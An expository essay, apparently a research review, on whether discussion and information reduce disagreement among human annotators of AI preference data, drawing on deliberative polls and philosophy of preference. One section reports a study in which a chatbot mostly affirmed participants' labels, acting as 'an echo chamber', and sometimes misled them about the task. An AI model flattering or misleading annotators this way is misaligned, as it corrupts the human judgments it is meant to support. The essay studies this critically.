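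The recorded conversations suggest that the experts learned from each other. They had set their displays to different scales, so the same wave could look large to one and small to another. In three cases, an expert's label depended on how many times they had gone through the recording, because some of a patient's characteristic patterns became clear only towards the end. Three disputes disappeared once the group had settled an earlier one nearby.

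A hospital could remove some of these causes without a meeting by setting a fixed display scale and having everyone review each recording twice. Other disputes arose because a 30-second stretch contained more than one sleep stage and the experts had to choose one. The group can agree on which stage to record, but allowing two labels would describe the stretch better.

Schaekermann and colleagues also describe work by Krause and colleagues in which doctors checked photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. The doctors identified substantially more of the disease cases by discussing them in person than by majority vote. We would expect this if a doctor who spots a small sign of damage can show it to two colleagues who missed it and would have outvoted that doctor. But a group that had merely become more willing to diagnose disease would also find more cases, so the gain is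 convincing only if false alarms didn't also rise.

### Discussion with a chatbot

Live groups are hard to organise because everyone has to be available at once and some people drop out. Khadar and colleagues replaced the group with Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model told to ask questions without adding outside knowledge. Each of 133 participants labelled one item from the sarcasm task and one from the relation task, discussed both labels with the chatbot and then had a chance to change them.

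Participants switched between the two labels on 23.9% of relation items, compared with 7.6% in the 2018 data, and on 6.2% of sarcasm items, compared with 11.4%. Only the difference for relation items was significant. The comparison is rough because the 2018 figures include labels that nobody discussed, and the two experiments recruited different people from different platforms.

On relation items with official answers, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, a net gain of eight correct labels out of 71. All of this gain came from sentences whose official answer was "not expressed":

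| Official answer | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed | 18 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| Not expressed | 20 of 45 | 29 of 45 |

Someone who always answered "not expressed" would have got 63.4% right, almost the same as participants achieved after the discussion. A chatbot that pushed everyone towards that answer could therefore produce much of the improvement without helping anybody understand the sentences. Khadar and colleagues found that the chatbot sometimes pushed participants that way by wrongly telling them that a relationship had to be stated outright, and some changed their labels as a result. They describe these mistakes as rare and say the chatbot more often corrected misunderstandings of the task. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors. It is unclear from the figures how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

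The share of labels that participants were very sure about rose from 57.5% to 85.3%. The chatbot may have caused this just by agreeing with people, since its most common type of message approved the participant's label. One participant called it "an echo chamber". Greater confidence is not evidence that annotators agree on an item, and Khadar and colleagues did not include agreement among their main measures.

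A model can also make annotators agree without any discussion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 study of subjective labelling tasks, found that annotators who saw a language model's suggested labels adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Language models then appeared to perform better when evaluated against those labels. An annotation company that let a chatbot argue for its own label could get the same result and mistake it for consensus among people.

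Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used a chatbot before a group discussion rather than in place of one. They had 1,173 Americans discuss public policies in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others wrote down their own reflections or watched an unrelated video.

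Talking to the chatbot affected when people changed their opinions more than how much they changed them. Before the discussion, opinions shifted by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale among people who had talked to the chatbot and 0.24 among those who had watched the video. During the discussion, the video group shifted more, by 0.70 points compared with 0.55. The total shift was about the same in both groups, so private reflection may produce some of the change that people credit to discussion. Of the people who watched the video, 17.4% gave a different rating afterwards even though they had learned nothing about the policy, so some changes after any discussion are probably ordinary inconsistency.

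### Giving the reasons to fresh annotators

If discussion reduces disagreement by supplying missing context, the same arguments should also increase agreement among annotators who did not take part. A researcher can test this by giving the arguments from both sides to new annotators from the same pool, who then label the item alone without seeing the votes or the final decision. Another new group should label the item without the arguments, to account for regression to the mean.

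Suppose the results for one item are as follows:

| Annotators | Share choosing A | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| New annotators without the arguments | 60% | 48% |
| New annotators with the arguments | 85% | 25.5% |
| Members of discussion groups, afterwards | 95% | 9.5% |

Discussion lowered the rate of disagreement by 38.5 percentage points, and the arguments alone lowered it by 22.5. So at least 58% of the reduction doesn't depend on being in a group. The other 16 points might come from group pressure, or from the chance to ask what somebody meant. A researcher could test which by letting new annotators question a neutral person who knows the arguments but not the decision.

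None of these experiments was a full version of this test. Chen and Zhang came closest by giving new annotators rules that came out of other workers' discussions. Drapeau and colleagues showed arguments to workers outside any group, but those workers saw only the opposing side and knew that someone disagreed with them. In an early trial, the researchers instead showed workers arguments for both answers before they chose a label, and accuracy did not improve. That is discouraging, although the test proposed here also measures agreement.

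*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a method that could make the test cheaper. Experts label cases on which several language models disagree and explain their choices. A model turns the explanations into revised instructions, and the researchers check how well models annotate with them. Like fresh annotators, the models get the experts' reasons without joining a discussion. But instructions that make models agree may not do the same for people, who would need to be tested separately.

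Agreement among fresh annotators would show that the reasons were persuasive, but the reasons might still be wrong. Where an official answer exists, researchers can check whether the labels moved towards it. Preferences usually have no official answer, but researchers can still check any factual claims in the arguments, such as "this answer gives the wrong dose". An objection like "this answer sounds cold" may only draw attention to something that other annotators don't mind.

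If fresh annotators don't converge, some members of the original group may have given in to pressure, or the arguments may have lost something when they were written down. Asking the original members again in private a few weeks later would help to distinguish these explanations. Members who gave in to pressure would probably return to their first label more often than ordinary inconsistency would explain, while those who changed their label because they noticed an overlooked word would have little reason to.

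## What deliberative polls show about disagreement

Since 1994, political scientists have run events that test what happens to people's private opinions when they learn about an issue and discuss it at length. These events, called deliberative polls, give participants far more time than annotation studies do. A typical one works like this:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the public and survey its opinions on several policies.
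2. Those who agree to attend receive a briefing with the main arguments for and against each policy. A committee of people with opposing views checks it for balance.
3. Over a weekend, participants discuss the policies in randomly assigned small groups. Moderators keep their own views to themselves and try to cover every side's arguments.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
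5. Participants privately fill in the same questionnaire again.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without getting the briefing or attending. Participants don't vote and don't have to reach a decision, so they have less reason to yield to others than the crowd workers whose bonus depended on their whole group choosing the correct answer.

A deliberative poll is meant to approximate the opinions people would hold with full information. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define a person's "full-consideration" attitude as the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which is close to a considered preference. They acknowledge that nobody can observe this attitude, so a poll can show that opinions changed but not that they moved closer to it. Whether the new opinions deserve more authority is a separate question.

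### America in One Room

In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought registered voters from across the United States to Dallas. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares the 523 people who completed the event with 844 controls. Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

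The researchers focus on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the rating scale and at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme raters. The table shows average ratings for four of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
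|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87, 1.84 | 7.52, 5.72 | 5.65, 3.88 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08, 7.94 | 3.49, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

By the researchers' count, the parties ended up closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, though their published averages show 23. The gap shrank significantly on 18 proposals, and on one more both parties ended up in favour. The average gap across all 26 fell by 23%, from 3.9 points to 3.0.

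Some of the convergence could be regression to the mean, because the proposals were chosen for how divided the parties initially were. But the control group's opinions hardly changed, so regression can't explain much of it. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

On 19 of the 26 proposals, both parties' averages moved in the same direction, and the gap usually shrank because one party moved further. We would expect this if everyone heard the same argument and it was newer to one party. Democrats, for example, became less keen on several expensive programmes after discussing the national debt. A slant in the event could have had the same effect. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but that doesn't rule out a slant in the briefing or the expert panels.

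Fishkin and colleagues also found that people who began at 0 or 10 softened, on average, on all 26 proposals. They moved significantly more than controls who started at the same extremes. Without that comparison, the change would mean little, because people who start at either end of the scale can only move in one direction.

Most of the changes in policy opinions did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from liberal to conservative. Ten months after the event, the scores had moved considerably back towards their starting points, and the remaining change largely disappeared when compared with the control group. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show how far apart the parties were on each proposal. But PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?*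 (2022), a summary by the researchers, also reports that participants mostly returned to their old policy views and feelings about the other party.

Other effects lasted longer. A year after the event, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 among controls. They were also following the election campaign more closely.

Participants may have returned to their old opinions for at least two reasons. They may have forgotten the facts and arguments that changed their minds, or heard only one side of them again once they were home. Or their new opinions may have depended on the friendly company of that weekend. The 2024 paper argues that the reversal doesn't matter for public consultation, which seeks people's opinions while the arguments are fresh. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce disagreement permanently by informing people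 once.

### A smaller gap but a similar spread

Luskin and colleagues looked for changes in disagreement across 21 deliberative polls, 11 of them in the United States. The polls included 372 small groups, which discussed various issues for a total of 2,601 combinations of group and issue. The researchers put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three quantities for each combination:

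Homogenisation = s₁ − s₂

Polarisation = (m₂ − m₁) × S

Domination = (m₂ − m₁) × R

s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the group's opinions before and after the event, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages. S is 1 if the group's average began above the midpoint and −1 if it began below, so polarisation is positive when the average moves towards the nearer extreme. R is 1 if the group's socially advantaged members (such as men or people with higher incomes) began above the group's average and −1 if they began below it, so domination is positive when the average moves in their direction.

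Groups did not strongly or routinely converge, move towards the nearer extreme, or move towards the views of their advantaged members. The standard deviation of opinions fell in 59.5% of cases, but only by an average of 0.013. A similar fall would occur if, in a group of 20 people with widely spread opinions, one person at each end moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases and towards the views of their advantaged members in 45% to 48%, depending on the type of advantage.

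Yet people changed their answers a lot, by an average of 20% of the length of the scale. Some of this was probably ordinary inconsistency, but random individual changes would mostly cancel out in a poll's average opinion, and that average also moved by about 9% of the scale. Learning and discussion apparently changed what people thought without making their opinions much more alike.

That seems to conflict with America in One Room, where the gap between the parties fell by almost a quarter. But the gap between two averages is only part of a population's disagreement. Suppose two parties of equal size have average ratings of 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale, with a variance of 6 inside each party. By the law of total variance, the overall variance is 10. Now suppose deliberation moves the averages to 3.5 and 6.5.

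| | Party averages | Variance inside each party | Variance between parties | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 and 7 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| After | 3.5 and 6.5 | 6 | 2.25 | 8.25 |

The gap has fallen by 25% but the total variance by only 17.5%, because people still disagree with members of their own party as much as before. If the variance inside each party had risen to 7.75, the total would still be 10 and the standard deviation wouldn't have changed.

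Disagreement within a party can rise. At America in One Room, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, which moved the party's average closer to the Democrats'. Two randomly chosen Republicans would have differed on the proposal 33% of the time before the event and 48% afterwards.

The choice of issues probably accounts for the rest of the difference. In the example, the standard deviation falls by the equivalent of 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice the average that Luskin and colleagues found. But the example resembles the 26 most partisan proposals, while their data include many issues with a smaller party gap to close.

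### Separating discussion from reading

A deliberative poll combines reading, discussion and questions to experts, so comparing opinions before and after doesn't show which of the three mattered. To find out, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues built a randomised experiment into a 2002 poll around New Haven, Connecticut (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). The 133 participants considered whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of the tax revenue from new businesses. Half the groups began with the airport and half with revenue-sharing. Everyone answered the questionnaire after the first session, when each half had worked on only one issue.

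On revenue-sharing, the session made a large difference. The researchers measured how much people preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to local control, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rose by 0.31 among participants who had just discussed this issue, but hardly changed among those who had discussed the airport. After the two halves swapped issues, the second half's average rose by 0.32.

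Opinions on the airport changed less, and the two halves didn't differ significantly. Most of that change seems to have happened before the weekend, while people were reading the briefing and talking to family and friends.

Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation has less effect on familiar issues. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year but mentioned revenue-sharing only seven times. Participants also began with better answers to factual questions about the airport than about revenue-sharing. This explanation is plausible, though two issues are too few to test it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of discussion from that of the expert panels, since each session included both.

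The result shows that sending people balanced information isn't always enough to change their answers. Giving annotators three pages of background on a task may not change their answers either. The result is about changes in average opinion, so it doesn't show that the session reduced disagreement.

### Agreeing on the question but not the answer

Deliberation may organise disagreement without removing it. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of choosing between coal, gas and wind power. People may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. They can then place the options on the same scale, even if they disagree about how much cost and pollution matter.

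Preferences are single-peaked if the options can stand in one line such that everybody has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Suppose a population has three equal groups with these rankings:

| Group | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| First third | Coal, gas, wind | Coal, gas, wind |
| Second third | Gas, wind, coal | Gas, wind, coal |
| Last third | Wind, coal, gas | Wind, gas, coal |

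Before deliberation, two-thirds prefer coal to gas, two-thirds prefer gas to wind, and two-thirds prefer wind to coal, so no option beats both of the others in a majority vote. The third who favour wind then realise that gas is closer to wind than coal is, and rank gas above coal. Everyone's preferences now fit a line from coal to wind with gas in the middle, and gas beats either alternative. But nobody has changed their favourite, so two randomly chosen people still have only a one-in-three chance of sharing one.

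Real populations never fit a line perfectly, so List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. Across 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, this share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The chance that two people had the same favourite fell by an average of about 5 points, and rose on only four of the issues.

Familiarity mattered, as it did in Farrar and colleagues' results on opinion change. The share of people who fit a line rose by 14 points on the least familiar issues but didn't rise, on average, on the most prominent ones. In New Haven, it rose from 52% to 80% for revenue-sharing but only from 77% to 81% for the airport. With three options and no ties, at least two-thirds of people will always fit some line, so the airport's initial 77% was only about 10 points above the minimum.

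People's rankings could also come to fit a line because they copy the politicians they support, without thinking about cost or pollution. List and colleagues found that the share of participants whose rankings fit a line rose by about 15 points among those who finished with more factual knowledge and by 5 points among the rest. That supports learning as the explanation, but better-informed people may also know better which ranking their politicians favour.

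### When like-minded people talk

Deliberative polls mix people with different views. Discussion among people who already agree can have a very different effect. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes a general tendency for such groups to move towards a more extreme version of their initial view. For example, opponents of a minimum wage are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other.

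One reason is that most of the arguments people hear in such a group support the same side. Another is that people compare themselves with the other members and adjust their views to fit in. Useful facts can also go unmentioned. According to a description Sunstein (2000) quotes, members become more reluctant to raise information that contradicts the emerging consensus.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 people in Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that opinions within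 liberal and conservative groups also became more alike, even when people stated them anonymously.

These changes can make agreement appear to improve while disagreement in the whole population grows. Suppose the two parties with averages of 3 and 7 each hold their own meeting. If the averages move to 2 and 8 and the variance inside each party falls from 6 to 4, disagreement measured within the meetings will fall by a third, but the total variance will rise from 10 to 13.

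Fishkin and colleagues argue that deliberative polls avoid group polarisation because they mix participants at random, supply arguments from both sides and keep the final answers private. Luskin and colleagues report results that fit this argument, with groups moving away from the nearer extreme slightly more often than towards it. An annotation team drawn from one office or online community has none of these protections unless its managers add them.

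### Who agrees with whom

The spread of opinions can stay the same even when individuals change their minds. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If their ratings become 8, 5 and 2 respectively, the spread is unchanged, although the strongest supporter and the strongest opponent have exchanged views. If their ratings instead become 3, 5 and 7, the spread shrinks but the three people stay in the same order.

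Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reordering "opinion mixing" and measure it with Kendall's τ. For every pair of people, they check whether the one who gave the higher rating before the event still does afterwards. τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, so it ranges from 1 (every pair keeps its order) to −1 (every pair reverses).

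The study covered two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll was about the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds, and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll was about generative AI and had 1,529 participants. Both had large control groups that only answered the surveys. τ was lower among participants than among controls on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, so deliberation was almost always followed by more mixing.

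The difference was consistent but small. In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls. This means that about 38% of pairs of participants reversed their order after deliberation, compared with 35% of pairs of controls, who only answered the survey twice. The figures for 2023 were 34% and 31%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that mixing reflects real reconsideration. Some of it may, but tired or careless answers at the end of a long event would also lower τ.

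Deliberation had less predictable effects on the variance:

| | Questions where variance rose | Median change in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, participants | 39% | −4.0% |
| 2022, controls | 3% | −6.8% |
| 2023, participants | 9% | −9.3% |
| 2023, controls | 2% | −5.8% |

In the 2022 poll, controls typically converged slightly more than people who had deliberated. Answering the same questions again was enough to lower the variance by about 6% or 7%. This also makes it harder to interpret the small fall in spread that Luskin and colleagues found. If a typical group began with a standard deviation of about 0.245, as in their illustration, a fall of 0.013 would lower the variance by about 10%. Much of that might have happened without deliberation.

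These figures leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. In the 2022 poll, such answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants. Some people who had no opinion at first therefore took a side, which could add disagreement that the variance figures don't include.

Goyal and colleagues also used a language model to score what 617 participants said at a third event, on American political and economic reforms. Groups tended to move towards the positions that their members' statements supported. This relationship was stronger when the statements included examples or anecdotes, but not detectably stronger when they included new ideas. That might suggest that missing information is not the main cause of disagreement, but the estimate for new ideas is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, and participants had already read a briefing.

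### From policies to chatbot answers

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to annotation. At America in One Room, group discussions and expert panels took about 15 hours, or 19 minutes per proposal. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study spent only seconds on each choice. A company couldn't hold a weekend of discussion for every pair of answers, but it could hold one about questions that affect thousands of pairs, such as how much detail a chatbot should give or when it should refuse.

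Annotators judging an answer for a stranger have less at stake than voters, who have party loyalties to overcome. Annotators may therefore change their labels more readily, but they may also think less carefully. Fishkin and colleagues cite research in which people tried harder to be accurate when they expected to justify their judgements or thought that the judgements would affect someone's life. A labelling form that asks only for a click provides little of that motivation.

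The missing information also differs in kind, because experts can tell voters what a policy is likely to cost but can't tell annotators whether the person who asked about coffee has hypertension. Deliberative polls are therefore more relevant to disagreements about verbosity or refusals, where annotators may lack arguments or general knowledge, than to disagreements about requests that leave out a fact about the user. They also reveal little about tasks with official answers, because people can disagree about a policy even when they accept the same facts.

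The work on single-peaked preferences suggests that discussion might make annotators' rankings more predictable even if they agree no more often on the best answer. Suppose annotators rank five answers that differ mainly in length. Discussion might lead them all to see length as the main difference, while some still want two sentences and others want a page. They would choose different favourites as often as before, but anyone who knew an annotator's ideal length could predict the rest of that person's ranking much better. Researchers who recorded only how often annotators agreed on the best answer would see no effect from the discussion.

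## Disagreement that full information would leave

Every experiment in which a missing fact brings annotators together makes a strong thesis more tempting: perhaps all disagreement about preferences is ignorance of one kind or another. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Disagreement falls when people learn more or reflect.
2. Whatever disappears in this way was ignorance.
3. With full information, the fall would continue until no disagreement was left.
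4. So all variance in preferences is epistemic.

More information reduces disagreement in some cases but not all. Context sometimes made annotators more confident without increasing their agreement, and in deliberative polls people changed their opinions a lot while the spread of opinion hardly changed. Some people also contradict themselves from one week to the next, and more facts about the item may not fix that.

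Disagreement can keep falling as annotators get more information without ever approaching zero. Suppose two annotators disagree on 48% of items, and three rounds of extra facts bring this down to 38%, then 33%, then 30.5%. Each round removes half as much disagreement as the one before. If that pattern continues, disagreement will never drop below 28%.

### Preferences that depend on the question

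People can change their answers without learning anything. A lone dissenter may give in to the group, and Drapeau and colleagues found that a skilled writer can persuade people of a wrong answer. If enough people switch to the same answer, disagreement falls even though no one is better informed.

In other cases, there may have been no settled preference to discover. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked for them. For one of these, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein went to a Las Vegas casino and offered people pairs of bets like this:

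| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 chance in 12) |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 chances in 12) |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they later named their lowest selling price for each bet, they asked more for the long shot 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

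The question stated the odds and prizes, so nobody lacked a fact about the bets. Slovic's explanation is that people asked to name a sum of money start from the prize and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas people asked to choose focus more on the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in a series of experiments with better incentives and other controls, but the reversals persisted.

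Changing the form of a question can also change how much people disagree. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. At these rates, two random people would disagree 44% of the time if asked to choose, but only 8% of the time if asked to fill in a number. The people who filled in a number knew no more about road safety, and most of them favoured the other programme.

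Preference datasets also collect judgments in different forms, such as comparisons in MultiPref and scores in HelpSteer2. The same person might choose the more accurate answer in a comparison but give the friendlier one a higher score.

Choosing can create a preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. An annotator with no view about two polite refusals might form one by choosing between them, then repeat it a week later as if they had always held it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic ask whether people sometimes have to build preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

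This account probably doesn't cover every choice. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs and surgical treatments. He also cites two studies that eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A defender of the strong thesis could say these participants had learned what the bets were worth to them, but the penalties would also lead someone with no settled preference to pick one and stick to it.

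### Testing whether a change came from information

One way to defend the strong thesis is to count a change of mind as informative only if the person endorses it afterwards and would have reached the same view after learning the facts in a different order.

It is easy to test whether the order in which annotators learn facts changes their preferences. Suppose they learn, in one order or the other, that a patient is anxious and that he has ignored earlier warnings about his health. If 80% end up preferring a blunt answer in both orders, the order made no difference to the overall split. If 80% prefer it in one order and 55% in the other, the two facts alone don't determine what people prefer, and a researcher who had used only one order would have mistaken an effect of that order for a considered preference.

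Endorsement is harder to interpret. Asking people in private whether they stand by a new answer should expose those who only gave in to the group, but people who have been cleverly misled may endorse their new view. *On the limits of idealized values* describes another problem case. Denny knows that donating $10,000 to a malaria charity could be expected to save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. He might well endorse that change, but he would have learned no new fact. Even if vividness counts as a kind of information, an equally vivid picture of evenings at the piano might change his mind back, so a fair test would have to make both options equally vivid.

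Measuring the change may also alter it. The philosopher Peter Railton points out in *Moral Realism* (1986) that merely reflecting on our preferences tends to affect which ones we express. Asking annotators to endorse their choices therefore gives them another chance to revise those choices.

Still, the two tests are useful. If a fact comes from a neutral source, changes people's choices in either order, and they are still content with the result weeks later, then ignorance of that fact is the best explanation for the disagreement it removed. This supports the thesis for the disagreement already resolved, but doesn't show what full information would do to the rest.

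### Aumann's agreement theorem

A theorem seems to show that the remaining disagreement would disappear too. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability a person gives an event before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

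Suppose two annotators start by giving even odds that the person who asked about coffee has hypertension. Each then reads a different earlier message from that person. The message the first annotator reads is four times as likely to come from someone with hypertension as from someone without it, so the first annotator's estimate rises to 80%. The message the second annotator reads is four times as likely to come from someone without hypertension, so the second annotator's estimate falls to 20%.

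The two annotators then tell each other their figures. If each knows how the other reasons and the messages are independent clues, both can work out how strong the other's evidence was, and both move to 50%. This isn't simple averaging, because if both messages had pointed towards hypertension, each annotator would have started at 80% and ended at 94%. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

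The annotators now agree about the asker's health, but they may still choose different answers. One may prefer the answer that praises antioxidants because needless warnings spoil a harmless pleasure. The other may prefer the one that opens with a warning because failing to warn somebody with hypertension seems much worse. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to this difference, because the annotators no longer assign different probabilities to the same event. Learning that a colleague dislikes needless warnings gives an annotator no evidence about the asker, and no reason to share the dislike unless they consider the colleague a better judge of such things.

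The theorem's assumptions are also demanding, even for beliefs about facts. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four that the usual statement leaves out. It must be common knowledge:

- which prior the two people share;
- that each updates it by the standard rule of probability;
- that anyone who knows something knows that they know it;
- that each updates only on truths.

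Weakening any one of these can allow two people with the same prior to disagree, even when each other's probabilities are common knowledge. Lederman thinks this helps explain how scientists can disagree after decades of debate, or jurors after a long trial, without being irrational.

The assumption of common priors is the biggest problem for the strong thesis. Two people have common priors if they would believe the same thing given the same information. Lederman quotes Aumann's justification that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information. The equivalent assumption about preferences would be that any two people with the same information would want the same things. But an argument for the strong thesis can't assume this, because it is what the argument is supposed to prove.

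### Disagreement without a mistake

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls used the term "burdens of judgement" for the reasons sensible people who think carefully continue to disagree. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Many concepts are vague in hard cases. And how people weigh evidence and values depends partly on their life experience, which is never the same for any two people.

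More facts may help when the evidence is complex, and a clearer rule may help when a concept is vague. But an annotator who has worked for thirty years as a nurse may weigh kindness against candour differently from one who has worked for thirty years as an accountant, and adding information to the request would not remove that difference in experience.

Rawls's explanation leaves open whether one of two such people must be wrong. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, considers whether both could be free of error. Olivia believes that Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity believes the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought carefully about them. Kölbel suggests that each may hold the view she ought to hold, so either would be making a mistake by changing her mind. He doesn't claim this for every dispute about taste. For example, someone who ranks two film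 stars by beauty but has forgotten what one of them looked like may change their mind after seeing a photograph.

A short proof appears to rule out faultless disagreement, in which two people disagree and neither is mistaken. Olivia thinks Matisse is the better artist, and Felicity thinks he isn't. If he is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken.

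One could avoid this conclusion by saying that the two women are only reporting their own preferences. Olivia would mean that she prefers Matisse, Felicity would mean that she doesn't, and both would be right. Kölbel rejects this because people distinguish between what they prefer and what is better. Someone who preferred Matisse on Monday but has changed their mind by Wednesday can say that their earlier belief that Matisse was better was false, even though they did prefer him then.

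Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective. A belief is mistaken if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective, and people may properly have different perspectives on questions of taste but not on other questions. If there are 25 chairs in a room, for example, nobody can correctly believe otherwise. John MacFarlane develops a related view in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), in which the truth of a claim such as "this is tasty" depends on the tastes of whoever assesses it.

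The wording of a labelling form therefore determines whether opposite votes contradict each other. Annotators who report which answer they prefer can vote differently and both be right, because each is stating a fact about themselves. If they report which answer is better, their votes contradict each other, and philosophers can argue about whether someone has made a mistake.

The strong thesis faces a problem on either view. A critic of Kölbel may insist that Olivia or Felicity must be wrong but accept that nobody could ever find out which, in which case more information wouldn't end their disagreement. To defend the thesis, the critic would also have to claim that people can come to know any truth. Kölbel shows that one of any two people who disagree would then have made a cognitive mistake. The claim that the truth can be known is plausible for the asker's blood pressure but much less so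 for the relative merits of Matisse and Picasso.

Faultless disagreement also differs from the disagreement in Aumann's theorem, where each person's opinion is evidence for the other. According to *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision*, discovering a faultless disagreement never makes it rationally necessary for either person to change their mind. An annotator who learns that a colleague gives hypertension a probability of 20% has a reason to reconsider, but Olivia has no such reason when she hears that Felicity prefers Picasso.

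### What a fully informed person would want

So far, "full information" has meant a long list of facts. Some philosophers have tried to define it properly because they want to explain what is good for a person in terms of what that person would want if fully informed. Richard Brandt defended such a view in 1979, and Peter Railton developed another.

In Railton's version, we imagine that a person A becomes A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about how to achieve an end. We then ask what A+ would want A to want. For example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie, even if he has little desire for them.

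Railton offers some support for the strong thesis. He observes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well, though a shared upbringing could shape both. He doesn't expect full information to produce agreement, because people and their surroundings differ. He assumes only that similar people in similar situations would have similar interests if they were fully informed.

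Full information may not produce a single answer even for one person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that such accounts are unworkable. To compare two possible lives, a fully informed self might have to know from experience what each is like. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the paper, describes two ways this could happen. The informed self could live the lives one after another, but then memories of earlier lives would affect the later ones. Someone who remembers travelling the world can't find out what it is like to be content in a village without ever having seen anywhere else. Or the informed self could forget each life before beginning the next. It would then experience each life as it really is, but the selves who lived them might rank them differently, with nothing to show which ranking to trust.

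Connie Rosati made two further objections in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviews. First, a person may not care what their fully informed self wants. For example, understanding how much it hurts friends to hear their faults listed requires empathy, and a person who has none may not care about advice from an empathetic version of themselves. Second, fully appreciating very different lives requires being very different kinds of person. An informed self able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" might have to be so changeable that they had no stable character on which to base a preference between the two.

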